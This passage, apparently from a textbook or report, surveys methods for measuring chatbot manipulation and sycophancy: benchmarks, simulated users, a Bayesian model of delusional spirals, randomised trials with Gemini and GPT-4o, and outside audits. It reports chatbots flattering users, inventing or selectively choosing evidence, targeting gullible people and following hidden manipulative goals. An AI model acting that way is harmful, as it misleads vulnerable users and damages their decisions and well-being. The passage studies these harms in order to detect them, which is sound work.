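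Researchers could combine several of these methods to find out whether Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned to represent gullible people or only to react to certain words. They could write new conversations in which users act gullibly but use none of the phrases from training. If the chatbot represents gullibility, a probe trained on the old conversations should recognise gullible users in the new ones and outperform a word-based classifier. Changing the activations that the probe reads should then change the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot had instead learned to target people who like red, the probe should fail on the new conversations, because favourite colour would not be linked to gullibility in them.

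## Offline tests and simulated users

Developers can run a trained model on prepared prompts before the public uses it. These *offline tests* work well for measuring propensity, because the model's replies show how often it uses a tactic. Measuring efficacy requires people or a substitute for them.

### Building a behavioural benchmark

To build a benchmark, researchers define the unwanted behaviour, write prompts that could elicit it, and choose a judge to decide whether it occurred. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for six *dark patterns*, which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They include favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend, sycophancy, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to tidy it. The researchers wrote example prompts by hand, had language models produce more in the same style, and reviewed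 the results. Fourteen models answered all 660 prompts, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged the 9,240 replies.

On average, 48% of replies showed a dark pattern, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they show how much the results depend on how each pattern is defined. Posing as a friend appeared in 77% of replies. The prompts for it came from lonely users who asked for friendship, so a judge could count a kind answer as posing as a friend. Sycophancy appeared in only 13%, but its prompts asked models to endorse conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as a flat Earth. A model can reject those claims and still flatter a user who describes a quarrel.

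To check the judges, three people labelled 1,680 of the replies. The share of labels on which a person and a judge agree can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. If each says "yes" to 10% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore use *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. GPT-4o's was 0.73. On harmful content, which is easier to recognise, all three judges scored at least 0.90.

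### Measuring social sycophancy

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for flattery where there is no factual answer to get wrong. They define *social sycophancy* as excessive protection of a user's "face", a sociologist's term for the image people want to have of themselves. It includes validating the user's feelings, hedging where clear advice is needed, and accepting the user's description of a situation without question. For each of these, the score is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts:

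$$S=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big(s_{\text{model}}(p)-s_{\text{human}}(p)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $s$ is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour in a reply and 0 if not.

Across 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, while people did so in 22%. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people.

These gaps could reflect different manners or values, so Cheng and colleagues added a test that needs no human baseline or judge model. They took 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum about who behaved badly and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they had done nothing wrong in 48% of pairs, siding with whoever was asking.

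Validation can also be appropriate. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for treating warmth as a sign of sycophancy, and demonstrates the problem using replies written to be as cold as possible. These replies passed ELEPHANT's three judges, but most failed a separate check for suitable emotional support. A developer who trained a model to lower its ELEPHANT scores could therefore end up with an unkind chatbot, because the benchmark would have become another proxy.

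### Results for 2026 models, and for the product people use

Most researchers test models through an *application programming interface* (API), the connection that programmers use. The public uses a website or app, where the company may add standing instructions and filters. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave ELEPHANT's forum prompts to four models through both the API and the consumer website. Each cell gives the API rate, then the website rate.

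| Model | Validates | Hedges | Accepts framing | Sides with both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96% → 96% | 75% → 92% | 63% → 93% | 20% → 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% → 93% | 33% → 64% | 45% → 60% | 22% → 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% → 89% | 39% → 61% | 63% → 59% | 11% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 90% | 40% → 46% | 62% → 63% | 82% → 43% |

Three of the four models sided with both people about twice as often on their websites as through their APIs, while DeepSeek's model did so about half as often. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. The study doesn't identify which feature of the websites caused the differences.

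The last column is the most reliable because the models answered with a fixed verdict. GPT-4o judged the other three, and Klem and Peters found that it agreed only weakly with people. On replies where two human raters agreed, the raters judged that 30% accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52%. Kappa between GPT-4o and the raters was 0.29. Cheng and colleagues had reported a kappa of at least 0.65 for the same judge, but they compared it with experts who had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. The absolute rates in the first three columns may therefore be too high, though the comparison between API and website is more reliable because the same judge scored both.

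Developers report their own tests in a *system card*, a document published with a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it claimed to have minimised sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 hedged less than any other model on general requests for advice, but it accepted users' unsupported assumptions most often, 95% of the time. A model can do well on one measure of sycophancy and badly on another, so readers of a system card need to know which kind the company measured and whether it tested the API or the finished product.

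### Conversations with a simulated user

Researchers have a language model play a vulnerable user over many turns to test whether a chatbot gives way under pressure or gradually joins in a delusion, which a single reply can't show.

Tests with simulated users begin with a persona. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) bases its personas on patterns from 40 sources and gives each one a neutral background, a recent source of distress such as a bereavement or lost job, a type of delusion, and sample messages that set the style. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines a mental health condition with something the user tries to get from the chatbot. One simulated user has depression and wants the chatbot to confirm that they are worthless, while another gradually makes the chatbot their main emotional support.

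In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations, through both the API and the ChatGPT website. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories, signs of mania and pseudoscientific speculation. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated the user. For the website tests, research assistants copied each message across by hand.

Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring the user to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers divided the total by the number of turns. The two assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 overall, but the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

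On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour through the API as on the website, the opposite of the usual pattern in Klem and Peters' study. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API connection two months apart, the behaviour reversed completely. A company can change a model without changing its name, so a test result may soon be out of date.

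Averages can also hide that a chatbot's behaviour gets worse during a conversation. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion at strength 1 on every turn has the same average as one that doesn't reinforce it at all for ten turns and then reinforces it at strength 2 for the next ten. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences of this kind between conversations with almost identical averages.

Twenty turns may also be too few. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the real chat records of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot that it was sentient were much more common in longer conversations. These behaviours may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have made them more likely. The 19 people weren't a random sample of users, so we can't tell from their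 records how common such conversations are.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

The largest validation studies concern customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people, who worked through 165 tasks with an AI assistant, with 31 language models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and rarely showed real frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback than people did.

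In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations overestimated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

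Neither study involved delusions, persuasion or people in distress, so the errors may differ in those cases. An overly cooperative simulated user might accept a chatbot's correction that a real person would resist, which would make the chatbot look safer. It might also follow the chatbot into a delusion more readily than most people would. *SimAI* (2026), which bases its simulated patients on psychological models, found failures similar to those experts had found by playing patients, but leaves open whether its results hold for real users. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that none of the earlier delusion tests it surveyed used real conversations between users and chatbots.

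A simulated conversation is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can produce a harmful reply, because the reply is real. It is much weaker evidence of how often people would get such replies or how the replies would affect them.

### A simulation of delusional spiralling

In *delusional spiralling*, someone becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could cause this in someone who reasons perfectly. They replaced the user with a mathematical model.

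The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in line with her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth.
3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
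4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot picked a fact at random.

Each claim multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.4=1.5$ in favour of whichever side it supports. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, which means odds of 99 to 1. To get there, the user must hear at least 12 more claims for the falsehood than against it, since $1.5^{12}\approx130$.

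They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common at a rate of 0.1, and happened in half of conversations at a rate of 1. A chatbot that made random claims, whatever the user had said, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so invented evidence was only part of the problem.

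### Why true statements were not enough

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to reporting true facts. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which fact to mention.

The model's own numbers show how this works. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two facts supports it, which happens $1-0.6^2=64\%$ of the time. When she voices the true belief, it can support that 84% of the time. If her confidence in the truth is $p$, the chance that the next fact supports the truth is

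$$0.84p+0.36(1-p).$$

This falls below one half when $p$ is less than about 0.29. If a run of misleading facts takes her below that point, further facts will on average push her towards the falsehood, even though they are all true. This happens because she mistakenly treats selected facts as a random sample.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often.

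| Chatbot | User | Sycophancy rates that significantly increased spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Unaware | 0.1 to 1 |
| Only true facts | Unaware | 0.1 to 1 |
| Can invent facts | Informed | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Only true facts | Informed | 0.2 to 1 |

Informed users were much safer. They soon noticed when a chatbot nearly always invented support for their views, and began to ignore it. They found it harder to detect selective use of true facts, so the truthful chatbot was more dangerous to them.

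Probability theory limits how often an informed user can be misled. If her assumptions about the chatbot are correct and she starts out 50% sure, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in this risk matters for a product with a billion users, since 0.1% of them would be a million people.

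The simulation shows that sycophancy alone can cause spirals, and that checking a chatbot's facts would not remove the risk. It can't show how common spirals are. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult and never ends the conversation early, while real people may reason less carefully than she does.

### Finding tactics that nobody listed

A benchmark covers only the tactics its designers thought of. Kran and colleagues experimented with nine dark patterns for their benchmark and kept six. An optimiser can find tactics that no benchmark covers. Standard sycophancy tests, for example, missed the chatbots that had learned to target gullible users. Developers can also fail to test for a tactic they know about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

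Designers can partly address this by comparing the model's replies to the same prompts before and after training, without having to name the tactic first. They could use sparse autoencoders to find features that distinguish the new replies from the old ones, as researchers have done with preferred and rejected replies. The prompts must still include whatever cue triggers the behaviour, and each prompt needs several replies because models vary from one attempt to the next. When Klem and Peters put the same prompts to the consumer websites three times, the judge gave all three replies the same label in only 76% of cases.

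*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a fixed list of behaviours, applying ELEPHANT to every published stage of three models' training. Models that have only learned to predict text often give incoherent answers, so a change in score may reflect better writing rather than more flattery. The study therefore reports separate rates for replies that are coherent and address the user's situation.

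Developers can look for problems even earlier, in the data that will supply the reward. In three data sets of preferred and rejected replies, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Strong optimisation could amplify this small gap.

Another approach is to read the conversations that earned the highest rewards. Suppose a new tactic appears in 100 of 100,000 training conversations. A reviewer who reads 200 at random has only an 18% chance of seeing it. But if half of those 100 conversations rank among the 200 with the highest rewards, a reviewer who reads the top 200 will find the tactic in a quarter of them. A tactic that raises rewards only slightly would rank too low to be found this way, so it also makes sense to read the conversations where the new model's reward most exceeds the old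 model's on the same prompt.

The reviewer must also recognise the tactic. In Williams and colleagues' study, a booking chatbot talked a customer out of a trip after the booking failed. A reviewer who read the conversation without the record of that failure could easily have mistaken the reply for sensible travel advice.

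## Randomised experiments with people before release

Developers need to test a chatbot with people to find out whether its tactics change them. A randomised trial can detect a change even when nobody can explain it, so it is well suited to systems whose tactics emerged through trial and error.

### What a trial needs

Each person has two possible outcomes: a score $Y(1)$ if they use a new chatbot and a score $Y(0)$ if they don't. Researchers can observe only one of these for any person, so they estimate the average difference between groups:

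$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]\approx\bar Y_{\text{new}}-\bar Y_{\text{comparison}}$$

The estimate is fair because chance alone decides who joins which group, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

Without a comparison group, researchers can mistake a change that would have happened anyway for an effect of the system they are testing. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot for a week became less lonely, but so did the comparison group. The chatbot's users were still less lonely than the comparison group on most days, so part of their improvement could be attributed to the chatbot.

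The comparison determines what a trial measures. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks with doing a different activity. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the current version.

Researchers should also fix their main outcomes in advance, since measuring many outcomes produces false positives just as testing many headlines does.

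Finally, a trial must last long enough, because results from the first few days can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people spent a month talking to an AI that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. The relationship-seeking version made them feel better at the time, but this advantage shrank with repeated sessions, and the month of use had no detectable effect on emotional health. Benefits can also arrive late. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a wellness app, the groups started level, but by week four the app's users reported more positive feelings than the comparison group.

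### Google DeepMind's nine studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some of the results first appeared in the documents Google published with the model.

Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they said how far they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

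- **Flip cards:** they read cards whose arguments favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal:** they talked to Gemini, which had instructions to promote one side without inventing information or deceiving them.
- **Told to manipulate:** they talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and made two decisions. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a bonus. In the health studies, they could ask to see an adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, as the researchers explained afterwards.

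The researchers measured belief change in two ways. They counted how many people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot crossed the midpoint. Among everyone else, they counted how many moved at least halfway to the extreme, such as from 60 to 80. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts, in the order flip cards, hidden goal, told to manipulate.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
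|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Strengthened their view | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

In finance, both chatbots changed beliefs far more than the cards did and persuaded more people to invest their bonus. In public policy, both changed beliefs and increased petition signing, but the rise in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the chatbot told to manipulate made more people switch sides, while the one with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on health decisions.

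These differences between topics depend partly on the cards. Akbulut and colleagues' health cards, presented as reviews from focus groups, strengthened 58% of views. Their finance cards, presented as analysts' opinions, strengthened only 17%, so they were much easier for the chatbot to beat. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

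To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the one with only a hidden goal. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any policy outcome, though the result is compatible with the chatbot told to manipulate having an advantage of up to about ten percentage points in getting people to switch sides. Instructions to manipulate did increase some changes of belief in finance and health, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations. Propensity therefore does not consistently predict efficacy, and a developer needs to measure both.

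Some tactics may backfire. Beliefs changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it cast doubt on other sources or blamed another group. However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

The counts of tactics are also approximate, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. When simulated participants replaced people, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants conversed differently from people.

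Every outcome differed between at least two of the countries, and India usually differed from the others. But these comparisons pooled all three conditions, including the cards. They show that people in different countries responded differently to the tasks, but they don't establish that the chatbot's added influence differed between countries.

The studies also had no group that talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal. A conversation may engage people more than cards do, even when the chatbot is fair, so the gap may not all be due to manipulation. For this reason the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

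### Comparing manipulative and neutral chatbots

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included a neutral chatbot. They assigned 233 people to consider either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each person worked through three cases, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist or a plan that amounted to blaming oneself.

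Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden goal. Its instructions assigned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one, but the points were not used to train the model. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

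| Result | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for purchases, but those in the table match its reported effect sizes.

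In the neutral group, where the chatbot was trying to help, about 28% of decisions about purchases became worse after the conversation. The hidden goal therefore accounts for about 33 of the 61 percentage points, which is still a large effect. Most people described the manipulative chatbots as helpful. In the purchase cases, 13% of those who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics.

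The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, which fits Akbulut and colleagues' results for public policy. A model with a goal may already choose effective arguments without the list, or the tactics may put off as many people as they persuade. But each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so Sabour and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the manipulative versions. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary user, so a bad choice had no consequences for them.

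### A month with ChatGPT

People may take longer to become lonely or dependent than to make a bad purchase. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial in which they asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine combinations. The main outcomes, registered in advance, were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that interferes with daily life.

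The clearest randomised result is that a chatbot's design can increase the time people spend with it. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. They also spent longer when they could choose the topic.

The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people given either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people given text. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These differences were small, at most about a tenth of a point on four- or five-point scales.

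Adjusting for usage also weakens the randomised comparison, because the conditions changed how long people talked. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice but relatively high with text, so comparing people at equal usage may mean comparing ordinary voice users with keener text users. Random assignment was supposed to prevent such differences. An unadjusted comparison of everyone assigned to voice or text would avoid this problem and measure the whole effect of voice, including any effect of the extra use.

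Dropouts create a similar difficulty. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study and met its requirements. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that each combination still had at least 99 people, so the numbers stayed fairly even. But different kinds of people may have left the voice and text groups. For example, people who disliked talking aloud may have dropped out of the voice groups.

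The trial's best-known finding is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT more each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so the loneliness may have come first. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly over the trial, but without a group that didn't use AI, the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of holidays or the season.

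To find out whether AI use itself matters, researchers need to assign people different amounts of it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) assigned some people to give up AI for 14 days and others for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group ($p=0.028$). This is better evidence that AI use can increase loneliness than the correlation in the ChatGPT trial. However, the participants knew they were abstaining, so they may have expected to feel better or made a point of seeing friends.

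Longer studies often don't assign people at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but this correction can't rule out other causes of the link.

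### How many people a rare harm requires

If a chatbot lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations in 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest, the average drop is only $0.02\times0.5=0.01$ standard deviations.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With $\Delta=0.01$, the trial needs about 157,000 people per group.

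In a trial the size of the one with ChatGPT, 2% would be about 20 people, or two for each combination of voice and topic. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, the estimated average effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That interval rules out a large average harm, but not one of 0.01 standard deviations.

Recruiting more of the people at risk helps enormously, because the required number falls with the square of their share:

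| Share of participants who are vulnerable | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 250 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 63 |

With a perfect screening test, researchers could find the 126 people they need by screening about 6,300. Even a mediocre test is useful. Suppose a questionnaire flags 90% of vulnerable people and 10% of everyone else. About 16% of the people it flags will be vulnerable, so the trial needs about 2,600 people per group, and the researchers must screen about 45,000 to fill the groups.

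Measuring everyone at the start also reduces the number of people needed. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the starting score removes 64% of the variance in final scores, so the original trial would need about 57,000 people per group.

Screening works only if researchers know what makes someone vulnerable. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to target people whose favourite colour was red, a trait no sensible screening questionnaire would include. A larger trial won't always solve this problem. If the chatbot improved well-being by 0.01 standard deviations in the other 98% of users, the gain would almost exactly cancel the harm to the targeted 2%, and researchers could not detect that harm from the average at any practical sample size.

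### What to add to a company's A/B test

Large companies have enough users to detect very small effects. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, so two groups of 157,000 would together have been less than 0.1% of the total. But the usual A/B test measures the wrong things for this purpose. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, measured approval and return visits, and flattery can increase both.

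The main addition is a measure of users' welfare. A company could ask a random sample of users about loneliness, or ask a month later whether they regret following the chatbot's advice. Surveys cost much more than recording clicks. If 5% of people answer, the company must invite more than three million per group to get 157,000 replies. The results could also be biased if one version makes unhappy users less likely to respond.

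Automated classifiers can cover far more people. Phang and colleagues used language models to look for signs such as seeking support or emotional dependence in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Most of the heavy users they studied almost never showed a given sign, while a few showed some signs in over half their conversations. The classifiers' results broadly matched users' survey answers. However, they are only a proxy, and some classifiers respond to the chatbot's style, so a more affectionate model will trigger a classifier for affection even if its users haven't changed.

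Companies should also choose in advance a few groups that might respond differently, such as teenagers, people who were lonely at the start and heavy users, and report results for each. They need to define heavy users by what people did before the test, because otherwise a version that encourages more use will change who belongs to the group.

A *holdout group* can reveal slower effects. The company keeps a random share of users on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Once every user has the update, the company has no group left to compare them with, and switching some people back may not undo its effects, as in the experiment on X's feed. Users in the holdout group miss any improvements in the new version, but the company should still give them urgent safety fixes.

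Before the test begins, the company should also decide what evidence of harm would end it. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level carry about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check lowers the overall chance to 5%. A company might reasonably accept more false alarms than that, since an unnecessary pause loses some weeks, while a missed harm could affect millions of people. A suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that may be linked to the chatbot should prompt an immediate review, because a statistically significant difference in such rare events could take months to appear.

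These additions help only if the company acts on them. A rule that allows release whenever a test finds no significant harm gives the company a reason to run small tests, which rarely detect harm. A safer rule would set the largest acceptable harm in advance and allow release only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse, both on average and in the groups most at risk.

### Exposing people to suspected harm

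Trials would be most informative if they included the people they could hurt most. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which protected the participants but left little evidence of how people with such conditions would respond. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small sums and invented choices. Google DeepMind also uses these studies to assess its models against a capability threshold for manipulation. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says the company is still working out how to test more serious situations ethically.

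Consent is also difficult, because people who know that a chatbot will try to manipulate them are likely to be on their guard. Sabour and colleagues therefore described their trial as a study of personalised help with decisions and revealed its purpose immediately afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ended theirs with an explanatory video and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. An explanation can correct a false belief about an invented supplement, but it may not reverse dependence that has grown over a month.

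Companies run ordinary A/B tests without asking each user. Phang and colleagues believe that experiments on emotional well-being should include only users who know about them and have chosen to take part, particularly when the researchers are looking for harm. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results may not apply as widely. That limitation seems acceptable when the suspected harm is serious.

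Defenders of such trials can point out that releasing an untested chatbot also exposes people to harm. A release affects far more people, usually without their specific consent, and has no comparison group. This is a good argument when there is real doubt about whether the chatbot is harmful. If the company already has strong evidence of harm, it should fix the chatbot, since testing it on vulnerable people would put them at risk and reveal little new.

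Researchers can often reverse the experiment so that nobody faces extra risk. They can assign some people who already use a chatbot heavily to a safer version, a usage limit or a break, as the study of giving up AI did. This design can include vulnerable people, because the treatment is meant to help them. It can't test a new product, but most updates replace a chatbot that people already use.

Even an ethical and well-run trial may not predict what happens after release. Participants earn money for staying in a conversation they might otherwise abandon, which could make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Small stakes have the same effect if people don't scrutinise a decision about a dollar. But a trial could also understate a chatbot's persuasiveness, because someone who has confided in it for a year may trust it far more than a participant who started using it ten minutes ago. Nobody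 yet knows which error is larger, so developers can't assume that a laboratory result is the minimum or maximum effect after release.

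## Audits by outsiders and legal duties to test

A company can run a careful trial and keep the results to itself, so regulators and independent researchers need ways to check its products from outside. How much they can learn depends mostly on their access. Anyone can open an account and record what a feed shows, but only people who can see the company's records can tell which versions it tested and what it rewarded.

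### Test accounts

An auditor can set up accounts that behave in fixed ways. If two accounts start out identical and only one lingers on sad videos, a consistent difference between their feeds is evidence that lingering changes what the platform recommends. The auditor needs many such pairs, because even accounts that behave identically may see different videos by chance.

Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi audited TikTok this way during the 2024 American election campaign. They ran 323 experiments over 27 weeks with automated accounts located in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos favouring one party, and the researchers then recorded what the feed recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing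 side. The imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for public measures of popularity such as likes and views. They could not see how long real viewers watched each video, so they couldn't tell whether TikTok's system favoured one side or followed its viewers' attention.

Test accounts can also show how quickly a feed changes. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International's research on accounts registered as children's. In some cases the feed went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. TikTok disputes such findings and points to its content rules and user controls.

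A test account that always lingers on sad videos shows what a feed can recommend, but not how many teenagers get such recommendations. The method also measures exposure and not harm, because a test account has no emotions.

Outsiders can use the same kind of access to check whether safety features work. Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's safety tools for young people either didn't work or were too hard for them to find. The researchers also criticised how easily users could dismiss reminders about time spent. Meta replied that the reminders were working as intended, because it meant to let young people decide whether to dismiss them unless their parents set stricter limits.

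### Data donated by users

Researchers can find out what real people see by asking them to install a browser extension that records their feed, or to request their data from the company and share it. Milli and colleagues used an extension for their audit of Twitter, and the study of delusional conversations relied on chat records from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them.

Donated data include personal histories that are hard to imitate with a test account. But donors may differ from other users. If a chatbot has harmed 2% of its users, and those people are five times as likely as others to donate their conversations, they will make up about 9% of donors. Researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting a random sample, though many people will refuse to share private conversations.

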